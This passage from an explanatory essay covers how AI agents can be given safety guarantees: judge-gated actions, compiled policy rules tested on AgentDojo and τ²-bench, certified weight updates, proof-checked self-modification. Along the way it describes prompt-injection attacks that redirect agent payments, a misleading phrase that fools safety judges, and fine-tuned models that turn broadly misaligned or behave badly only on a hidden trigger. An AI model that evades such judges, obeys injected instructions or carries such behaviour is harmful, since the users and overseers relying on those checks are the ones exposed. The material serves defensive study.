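### When a rule needs a judge

Ray's third rule for the same kind of assistant is never to email personal data to anyone who isn't on the approved list. This is also a safety property, but a gate can't enforce it with a lookup because no table records whether a message contains personal data. A message about "the widow at number 12 who has just come out of hospital" names nobody, yet the neighbours will know who she is. In practice the gate has to rely on a judge, usually another language model, which will sometimes be wrong.

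A judge typically gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score at or above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate actions. The information available about an action limits how good this trade-off can be. Improving the trade-off requires a judge that has more information or uses what it has better.

The bank can choose the threshold from examples of violations. Suppose it has 99 of them and wants to miss at most 5% of future violations. It sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. The 99 scores divide the scale into 100 intervals, and a new violation from the same source is equally likely to land in any of them (ignoring ties). Five of those intervals lie below the threshold, so the chance of missing the violation is 5%, however good the judge is. With a worse judge, the gate blocks more legitimate actions.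 With fewer than 19 examples, even the lowest score is too high a threshold for a 5% target, so the gate has to block everything.

That happened in Ray's main test, where 23 judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. Of these, 97 were legitimate tasks and 35 were violations. Half of the violations were needed to check the results, which left 17 or 18 for setting the threshold. That was too few for a 5% target, so every judge's threshold blocked everything. The same would have happened with a nearly perfect judge.

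At a target miss rate of 10%, there were just enough examples, and the threshold became the lowest score of any violation among them. One judge, Gemma-2-9B, then missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. At a 20% target it missed 13.8% of violations, but with so few examples the true rate could be above 20%.

Results were much better on a small set of 60 hand-picked actions, where a judge with 7 billion parameters wrongly blocked only 3% at the 10% target. The AgentDojo judges also saw instructions without the surrounding conversation, which can matter a great deal. In another test, Ray made 123 pairs with the same proposed action and the same text, differing only in whether the instruction came from the user or from an untrusted document. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the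 unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108.

Longer conversations make the target harder to meet. If the bank wants at most a 5% chance of a missed violation in a conversation of 20 actions, the simplest method is to allow 0.25% for each action, which requires at least 399 examples. Scoring each conversation as a single example avoids this, but the bank then has to collect whole conversations that are representative of those it will see.

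All of these figures assume that future violations resemble the examples, but they may not if someone words a request to mislead the judge. When Ray added one short misleading phrase to the 35 violations, 8 of the 11 judges tested missed clearly more of them, with miss rates rising by 20 to 60 percentage points. The phrase wouldn't affect the cap, because the gate adds up the total without reading the text.

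Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 test tasks that included attempts to misuse it. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced the number of successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all proposed actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was present, because a block had led the agent to act differently. Tests without a gate therefore can't establish how well a judge will work in one. The proof about the cap doesn't have this limitation, because it covers whatever the model proposes after a block.

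### Compiling a written policy

Most organisations write their rules in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into a form a gate can check. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that does most of this work. A language model, Gemma-4-26B, reads the policy and proposes rules, and ordinary programs do the rest. Each rule applies to certain tools, which are operations the agent can call, such as "cancel reservation". The rule blocks them either while a condition holds or until it holds.

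The model can only choose conditions, such as "the ticket is basic economy", from a fixed list that people have prepared. Each condition on the list comes with a program that evaluates it. The compiler runs the model five times and keeps the rules that a majority of the runs produce. The finished gate never calls a language model and makes each decision in a few microseconds.

The compiler repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 rules proposed for an airline's policy (37%) and 7 of the 53 proposed for a shop's (13%) because they could not have worked as written. It also merged duplicates and dropped rules with too few votes, which left 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop.

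The shop's policy, for example, requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. No customer could then have been authenticated, so the compiler exempted those two tools. One airline rule required the customer's approval even to look up a flight's status. Other rules depended on information that their tools never receive.

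The compiler finds such faults by comparing names in the rule with lists of tools and their inputs, so the checks always finish. When Yu and colleagues turned the checks off in a separate experiment, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A more powerful language model made some of the same kinds of mistake. The checks examine only one rule at a time, so two rules can still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

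These checks also cannot detect a rule that works but misstates the policy. A telephone company's policy required the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule instead forbade payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which the policy allowed them. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

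They then tested the gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The agent was the same Gemma model. They repeated the airline test with the same ten rules on Llama-3.3-70B, an unrelated model. The table includes only actions that change the records, such as a booking or a refund.

| Test | Changes made | Changes that broke the policy | Tasks completed |
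|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma, no gate | 353 | 66.3% | 39.2% |
| Airline, Gemma, gate | 116 | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| Retail, Gemma, no gate | 611 | 30.8% | 52.4% |
| Retail, Gemma, gate | 582 | 6.9% | 50.2% |
| Airline, Llama, no gate | 413 | 86.9% | 22.8% |
| Airline, Llama, gate | 28 | 7.1% | 46.8% |

Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, since counting with the gate's own rules would have been circular. The violation rates without a gate depend heavily on how one reads the requirement to get the customer's approval. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, Gemma's rates without a gate drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. The gate still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

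In the airline tests, the agents made far fewer changes with the gate than without it, yet completed more tasks. The benchmark compares the final records with the correct ones, so a forbidden change usually means a failed task, and blocking it gives the agent another chance. Gemma's gain on single attempts could be due to chance, but its gain in completing a task two, three or four times in a row was statistically significant. Llama's gain was also significant, while the small loss in the retail test was not.

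### Why violations remained

A deterministic gate always applies the rules it has, but those rules may not cover the whole policy. Gemma's three remaining airline violations all concerned baggage charges, for which the compiler had produced no rule. Of the 40 retail violations, 21 broke two requirements the compiler had missed, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. Another five broke a third missed requirement, to look up the order first.

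The other 14 violated the approval requirement, which did have a rule, but the compiler had not applied that rule to the tool that changes a customer's address. Nine of these violations were calls to this tool, and four were later changes that relied on the same approval. In the last case, the gate allowed a change that the same rules refuse when replayed, so either the software or the facts it had must have been different the first time.

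The true number of violations is probably higher, because the handwritten rules used for counting don't cover the whole policy either. When another language model reviewed a sample of 160 changes against the full text, it flagged 14 that broke requirements neither set of rules covers. If the compiler misses a requirement, the gate never enforces it and no error message appears.

Compiled rules can also block actions that the policy allows. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights, but elsewhere it allows these passengers to upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. The gate refused such upgrades. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. Yu and colleagues found it only by reviewing individual refusals.

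### What legitimate tasks lose

Yu and colleagues used the four sets of tasks in AgentDojo to measure how much the gates reduce task completion when nobody is attacking. The benchmark has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each set and compiled it. With the gate, the share of tasks that Gemma completed fell by 5.0 percentage points for travel, 8.3 for banking, 22.5 for office work and 76.2 for the messaging service Slack, where it dropped from 90.5% to 14.3%. The travel and banking losses could be due to chance. The banking loss may also be understated, because the researchers had revised that policy after seeing an earlier version interfere with legitimate tasks.

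Most of the difference comes from a rule that the agent may act only on targets the user has named, such as a person, a channel or a web address. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, and the banking rule also accepts anyone in the transaction history. A Slack user is more likely to ask the agent to read an article a colleague posted and send a summary to the team. The agent has to find the link in a message, and the gate can't distinguish a colleague's link from an attacker's. Even in banking, the gate blocked a customer's request to pay a bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

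The banking gate stopped every payment to an attacker's account, and attackers never reached their goal in 288 tests of one model and 140 of the other. Without the gate, they succeeded in 46.5% of tests with Gemma and 44.1% with Llama. The same three rules protected both models, as expected, because the guarantee doesn't depend on what the model proposes.

Harm through permitted actions did depend on the model. In 8 of the 288 tests, Gemma followed an attacker's instructions to send money to someone already in the transaction history, for a total of $710. Llama did so in 11 of 140 tests, for a total of $41,250. The gate allowed these payments because the policy permits known recipients and the gate treated any payment to a known recipient as one the customer had asked for. Yu and colleagues suggest allowing a payment only if the customer asked for that particular payment, but have not tested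 this. For a request like "pay my sister back", the gate would again need a judge to decide which payment the customer meant.

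## What a model update does to a guarantee

Before long, the bank will fine-tune its language model (train it further on a small set of examples) or replace it with a newer one, and it will have to retrain the fraud network whenever thieves change their methods. Whether a guarantee still holds after such an update depends on what it is about.

The proof of the daily cap is about the gate, so it covers every sequence of proposals, including those from a model nobody has trained yet. Similarly, Yu and colleagues' ten airline rules worked unchanged with a second model. But the proof's conditions must still hold, and they may not if the new assistant comes with a web browser. A gate that uses a judge also needs new examples, because its threshold came from past violations and a new model's violations may look different.

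A change to the rules does require a new proof. If the bank raises the cap to $1,000, the search has to run again, this time through 2,004 states, which takes a computer almost no time. Lowering the cap during the day is harder. If Ana has already received $400 when the cap drops to $300, her total is above the new cap even though the gate has worked correctly. The bank has to decide what the new rule requires in such cases, and the search has to start from every total that the old rules allowed. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) covers the switch itself. In its formal model of AI agents, a checker must accept new rules before they take effect, and they take effect in a single step that comes either before or after any given action. Proofs in Lean show that the required invariants hold in both orders.

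When a model's weights change, a proof about the old weights no longer applies unless it also covers the new ones. Test results apply only to the model tested, so the 3,000 clean conversations, which showed that the old model's failure rate was probably below 0.1%, are no evidence about its replacement. The bank can run the same conversations again, but a clean result gives the same bound only if the developers didn't use those conversations to train or choose the new model. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000 without a failure. If developers try 20 such models, and the models fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

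Theorems about a class of systems still apply after retraining if the new model belongs to the same class. Retraining a ReLU network produces another ReLU network, so an algorithm can still decide whether it meets a linear requirement. The undecidability results for idealised transformers also continue to apply to that class.

### A small change to one weight

The two-unit network from earlier becomes a family of networks if we let one weight vary:

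f(x) = ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x − 1)

With w = 1, this is the network whose output never exceeds 1. Suppose further training changes w to 0.9. For x up to 1, the second unit outputs 0, so the change in w has no effect and every test on these inputs gives the same result as before. For x above 1, f(x) = x − 0.9(x − 1) = 0.9 + 0.1x. So f(2) is 1.1, f(1,000) is 100.9, and the output grows without limit as x increases.

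The original claim, that f(x) ≤ 1 for every x, holds exactly when w is at least 1. The trained weight was exactly 1, so any decrease would have broken the guarantee. A weaker claim can still hold after a small decrease. Suppose the inputs always lie between 0 and 2 and the bank can accept outputs up to 1.2. For x up to 1, f(x) = x, which is at most 1. Between 1 and 2, a smaller w gives a larger output, and with w = 0.8 the output is 0.8 + 0.2x, which reaches 1.2 at x = 2. So f(x) ≤ 1.2 on these inputs for every w ≥ 0.8.

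This is a certified region of weights. One proof covers infinitely many networks, and after an update the bank only has to compare w with 0.8. If training gives 0.7, the bank can use 0.8 instead and keep the guarantee, though the network may learn less from its new data.

### Certified regions for larger networks

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to networks with many parameters. It starts with a score φ that measures how badly a model does on one example, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a limit δ, a locally invariant domain is a connected set of parameter settings that includes the current one and in which every setting has an average φ of at most δ over the task's data. With the 0-or-1 score and a δ of 0.1, every model in the domain is right on at least 90% of that data. If the current setting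 meets the limit, it forms such a domain on its own, but that domain allows no updates, so the aim is to find a large one.

Finding the largest possible domain is intractable, so the researchers look for a box, which has an interval for each parameter. To check a box, they take an example and calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could output for any parameters in the box. They count the example as right only if the correct answer's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other answer. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. An optimiser then enlarges the box as long as the calculated accuracy stays high enough.

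Once there is a box, an update can come from any training method and any data, even data an attacker has chosen. If a parameter ends up outside its interval, the software moves it to the nearest end, a step called projection, which guarantees that the updated model is in the box. To protect several earlier tasks at once, the parameters must stay in the overlap of all their boxes, which leaves less room for each later update. Keeping some of the old data helps, because the software can then calculate a new box around the current parameters.

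The definition concerns all the data a task could produce, but the calculation uses only N examples. To allow for sampling error, the accuracy calculated on the examples must exceed the target by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where 1 − β is the confidence level. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires a calculated accuracy of 93.9%. With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.2 points. The formula assumes that the examples are a random sample and that the box wasn't fitted to them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for separate evaluation data, but their pseudocode uses the same data to train the model and to calculate the box, so the formula wouldn't be valid for that box.

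In one test, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time and had to choose among all the digits it had seen. When a simple box of parameter intervals protected the first pair, accuracy on the second pair was only 20%. The optimiser had mostly widened the intervals of parameters that make little difference to the output. The researchers then used a sample of the second pair to find the parameters that matter most for it, and froze the other 82.5%. This raised the average accuracy to 73% over 15 runs. Without such a sample, the best average was 39%. A poor prediction of the next task doesn't affect the guarantee for the first pair, but it can limit how well the network learns that next task. Training on two pairs took 43 seconds, against 16 for ordinary training.

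In the language tests, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used models from OpenAI and other companies to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trained a single linear layer to classify the lists. They certified a box for a layer that detects hate speech in one collection of comments, then updated the layer on each of five other collections. They did the same for a layer that classifies English reviews as positive, neutral or negative, and updated it on reviews in other languages. The boxes guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task, and accuracy on the new task was often close to that of a standard method with no guarantee.

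The language models themselves never changed in these tests, so the results don't show that an update to a whole language model can be certified. The calculated bounds get looser with every layer, so in a deep network the intervals for the early layers may have to be so narrow that those layers can hardly change.

The guarantee also concerns average accuracy. If the bank's fraud network is right on at least 90% of transfers like last year's, its errors could still include every theft of a particular kind. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) applies weight intervals, as in the example with w, to requirements that cover every input in a set. Its method calculates bounds on the outputs the network could produce with weights in those intervals, and reuses the result until an update moves a weight outside its interval. Wider intervals allow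 larger updates but give looser bounds, which may no longer prove the requirement.

### Reusing an old proof

If the new weights are outside every certified region, the bank has to verify the network again. The old proof can still save work. An updated network usually behaves much like the old one, so the branches the verifier used before will probably work again.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN that starts from the final branches of the old proof, calculates new bounds for each, and branches further only where the new bounds are too loose. It also drops splits that helped little the first time. In a small example with four ReLU units, verifying the updated network takes nine bound calculations from scratch, five with the old branches reused, and three with the unhelpful splits dropped as well. In experiments,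 IVAN was up to 43 times as fast as starting again. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks.

Ugare and colleagues also proved that if the weights change by less than a certain amount, the old and new proofs have the same branches. IVAN still calculates every bound with the new weights, so its proof is as reliable as one made from scratch. It can also detect that the requirement no longer holds.

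Verifiers can skip even more work when the network stays the same and only the question changes. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save the combinations of on and off units that a verifier has ruled out. A combination that can't lead to a violation for inputs between 0 and 2 can't lead to one for inputs between 0 and 1 either, so the verifier can rule it out again without checking. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. The same shortcut would be unsound if the weights changed. With w = 1, the output can't exceed 1 while the second unit is on, but with w = 0.9 it does at x = 2.

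*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) therefore tests each saved combination of on and off units on the new network before relying on it. The method is for networks compressed by rounding the weights or removing some of the units. An old proof may branch on units that no longer exist, so the method first reduces each combination to the smallest set of on and off units that rules out a violation, which is also quicker to check.

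All these methods need an earlier proof to start from. They help with the fraud network, but not with the large language model in the payments assistant, because nobody has such a proof for it.

### Proving how the weights changed

The bank may not be able to see the new weights, for example if a supplier adapts a language model for it and keeps the weights secret. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, designed zero-knowledge proofs that let the supplier show how the new weights differ from those of a known base model. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the recipient that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

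The supplier can prove that the total size of the change is below a limit, that only a few parameters changed, or that the change to a table of weights has low rank, which means it is a sum of a few simple patterns. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, makes low-rank changes. To prove low rank, the supplier first commits to the old weights, the new weights and the patterns, which hides them but prevents later alterations. The supplier must then show that an equation between them holds at a random point. If the rank is too high, the chance that the equation holds anyway is less than 1 in 2²⁴³.

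In a test on GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, the proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 megabytes long, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of changes. The prototype only simulates part of the cryptography, so a real implementation could take more or less time. Shang and colleagues also proved that unless the changes have some structure, a proof with a purely statistical guarantee must grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

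In the paper's tests, the schemes for rank and for the number of changed parameters each rejected all 500 false claims. The scheme for total size rejected 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the permitted size, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's formulas. This scheme adds up all the changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this 40 times, and rejects the update if any total is above a threshold. With the settings given, the threshold is about 4.4 times the permitted size, so at least one of the 40 totals for such an update should exceed it in only about 13% of tests.

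Shang and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect proof of this kind shows only how the weights changed, which doesn't establish how the behaviour changed. Changing the single weight w from 1 to 0.9 is a small, sparse, low-rank update, but it removes the upper limit on the output.

A certified region, meaning a range of weight changes within which a model is proved to meet a requirement, could extend a guarantee from a base model to a supplier's secret update of it. Suppose the base model has been proved to meet a requirement even if every weight moves by up to 0.01. A sound proof that the total size of the update is at most 0.01 would then show that the secret model meets the requirement too, because no single weight can move by more than the total.

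### Narrow training with broad effects

Retesting only the behaviour that an update was meant to change can miss the most serious effects, as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no explanation. The new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or recommended illegal acts.

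On a selected set of questions, 20% of the answers from the model fine-tuned on insecure code were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters more than their content.

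Figures like the 20% depend heavily on the questions, the judge that scores the answers and the thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, so the 20% is not a general failure rate. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of data known to cause the effect, and used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 sets they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had become worse. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

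If the bank fine-tunes its assistant to write spreadsheet formulas, it should therefore repeat its tests of payments, privacy and advice as well. Those tests may still miss misaligned behavior. Betley and colleagues also produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, which a random sample of conversations may not include. The gate would still enforce its rules, but harm from payments that the rules allow could become more common.

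### Programs that rewrite themselves

In these examples, people decide when to update a model. An advanced AI system might repeatedly rewrite its own program, and Gumbau Mezquita studies whether a guarantee can still hold after these rewrites. In this setting, an updater is any algorithm that takes a program's text and always returns the text of the next program.

The main theorem assumes that an update's effect depends only on the program's behaviour, not on its code; that a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe both before and after the update; and that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it keeps its status as safe or unsafe after the update.

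The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the update leaves this program's status unchanged". This property is semantic by the first assumption. It is also non-trivial, because the program that never answers has it and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it.

The theorem doesn't imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that even when we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the updater changes every program so that it no longer answers any input except 0. No program is safe after this update, so if we know a program is safe, we also know the update will make it unsafe. The theorem holds in this example only because no algorithm can decide which programs were safe before the update.

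A different example does support the conclusion. Suppose the current program only displays the description of a Turing machine M and an input w, and the updater replaces it with a program that simulates M on w and pays a stranger if the simulation halts. The current program is safe for every M and w, but its replacement is safe exactly when M runs forever on w, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether the update preserves safety. This example also covers prohibitions, which the theorem leaves out because a program that does nothing complies with them.

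### One check for every finite system

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one finite system, but argues that a lasting guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration at once, because a system that keeps changing could end up in any of them. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no general method can provide such a guarantee.

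Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether any given statement of first-order logic is true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and first-order statements describe these objects and relations using terms such as "for all" and "there exists".

To prove this, take any Turing machine M and write a statement that describes a table of its run, with one row for each step, as in the tiling puzzle, and the halting state in some row. If M halts, its whole run fits in a finite table, so some finite structure makes the statement true. If M never halts, no finite structure does. The statement's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever, which no algorithm can decide.

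An algorithm can confirm that a statement fails in some finite structure by checking larger and larger structures until it finds a counterexample. No algorithm can confirm every statement that holds in all finite structures. If the size of the structures has a fixed limit, the problem is decidable, though the search may take far too long to carry out.

Like Rice's theorem, this one still allows proofs of particular statements. For example, a gate with ten recipients and a gate with ten million are different finite systems, but the search through 1,004 states covers both.

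### Accepting only changes with a proof

Gumbau Mezquita's broadest conclusion is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. We can test this with an updater that accepts a change only if it comes with a proof. Suppose the bank starts with a program that it has proved safe, and all later changes have to go through a fixed routine:

1. The system proposes a new program, together with a proof that this program meets the bank's specification.
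2. A checker reads the program and the proof. If the proof is valid, the new program replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays.

Because the first program is safe and each replacement has a valid proof, every version is safe, however many there are, and nobody has to predict what the system will propose. The argument requires that the formal system proves only true statements, that the checker works correctly, and that no version can alter the checker or the specification.

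The program's behaviour can keep changing indefinitely. As a trivial example, version n could display the number n and pay nobody. A more useful program could add a new kind of payment schedule every month, each time with a proof that all its transfers go through the approved routine. So the conclusion that only unchanging systems can stay certified is false for systems of this kind.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply here because this updater never makes a safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a restricted updater can avoid the theorem, though it loses some ability to improve itself. The paper also defines a general system as one that can modify itself without restriction, so its conclusion about general systems is partly a matter of definition. A system that must prove its changes safe can still carry out any computation, as long as its access to the payment system stays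 within proven limits.

The paper raises three objections to checking each new version:

- There is no guarantee that the check will succeed. This is true, and some safe improvements will have no proof that anyone can find. The system then has to do without the improvement, but it remains safe.
- The system has to stop and wait for the verdict, or else run a version that nobody has certified. But the old version, which already has a proof, can continue to run while the checker examines the new one.
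- A supervisor capable enough to check a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This assumes that a weaker supervisor can only observe a limited part of the system's behaviour, much like the assumption behind Agarwal's statistical barrier. A proof checker reads the program and its proof instead, as in proof-carrying code, so it can be a small program that never changes.

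The paper is right that testing alone can't guarantee that an updated system is safe. For any schedule of finite tests, it constructs a series of programs in which each version passes all its tests but misbehaves on some input they don't cover. A system that pauses after every change to pass another round of tests could therefore be unsafe at every stage.

Nobody can yet write such proofs for changes to the weights of a large language model, which is the main practical difficulty. Developers can instead let the model and the software around it change freely while a fixed program checks the results. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes AI agents that look for mathematical proofs and keep rewriting their own tools and working methods. They can't alter the part that checks each finished proof in Lean. A bad change may lead the agents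 to find fewer proofs, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid one.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies a similar approach to agents that use tools. Its software gained new abilities over six releases while the core that controls actions stayed the same. A machine-checked proof shows that actions can't bypass the core, but the proof is about a model of the software, not the code itself.

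A system could replace its own proof checker with a faster one, given a proof that both accept exactly the same proofs. It couldn't justify moving to a stronger formal system in the same way. A stronger system proves everything the old one does and more. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it can't prove the consistency of a stronger system either. People would have to decide on other grounds whether to trust the stronger system.
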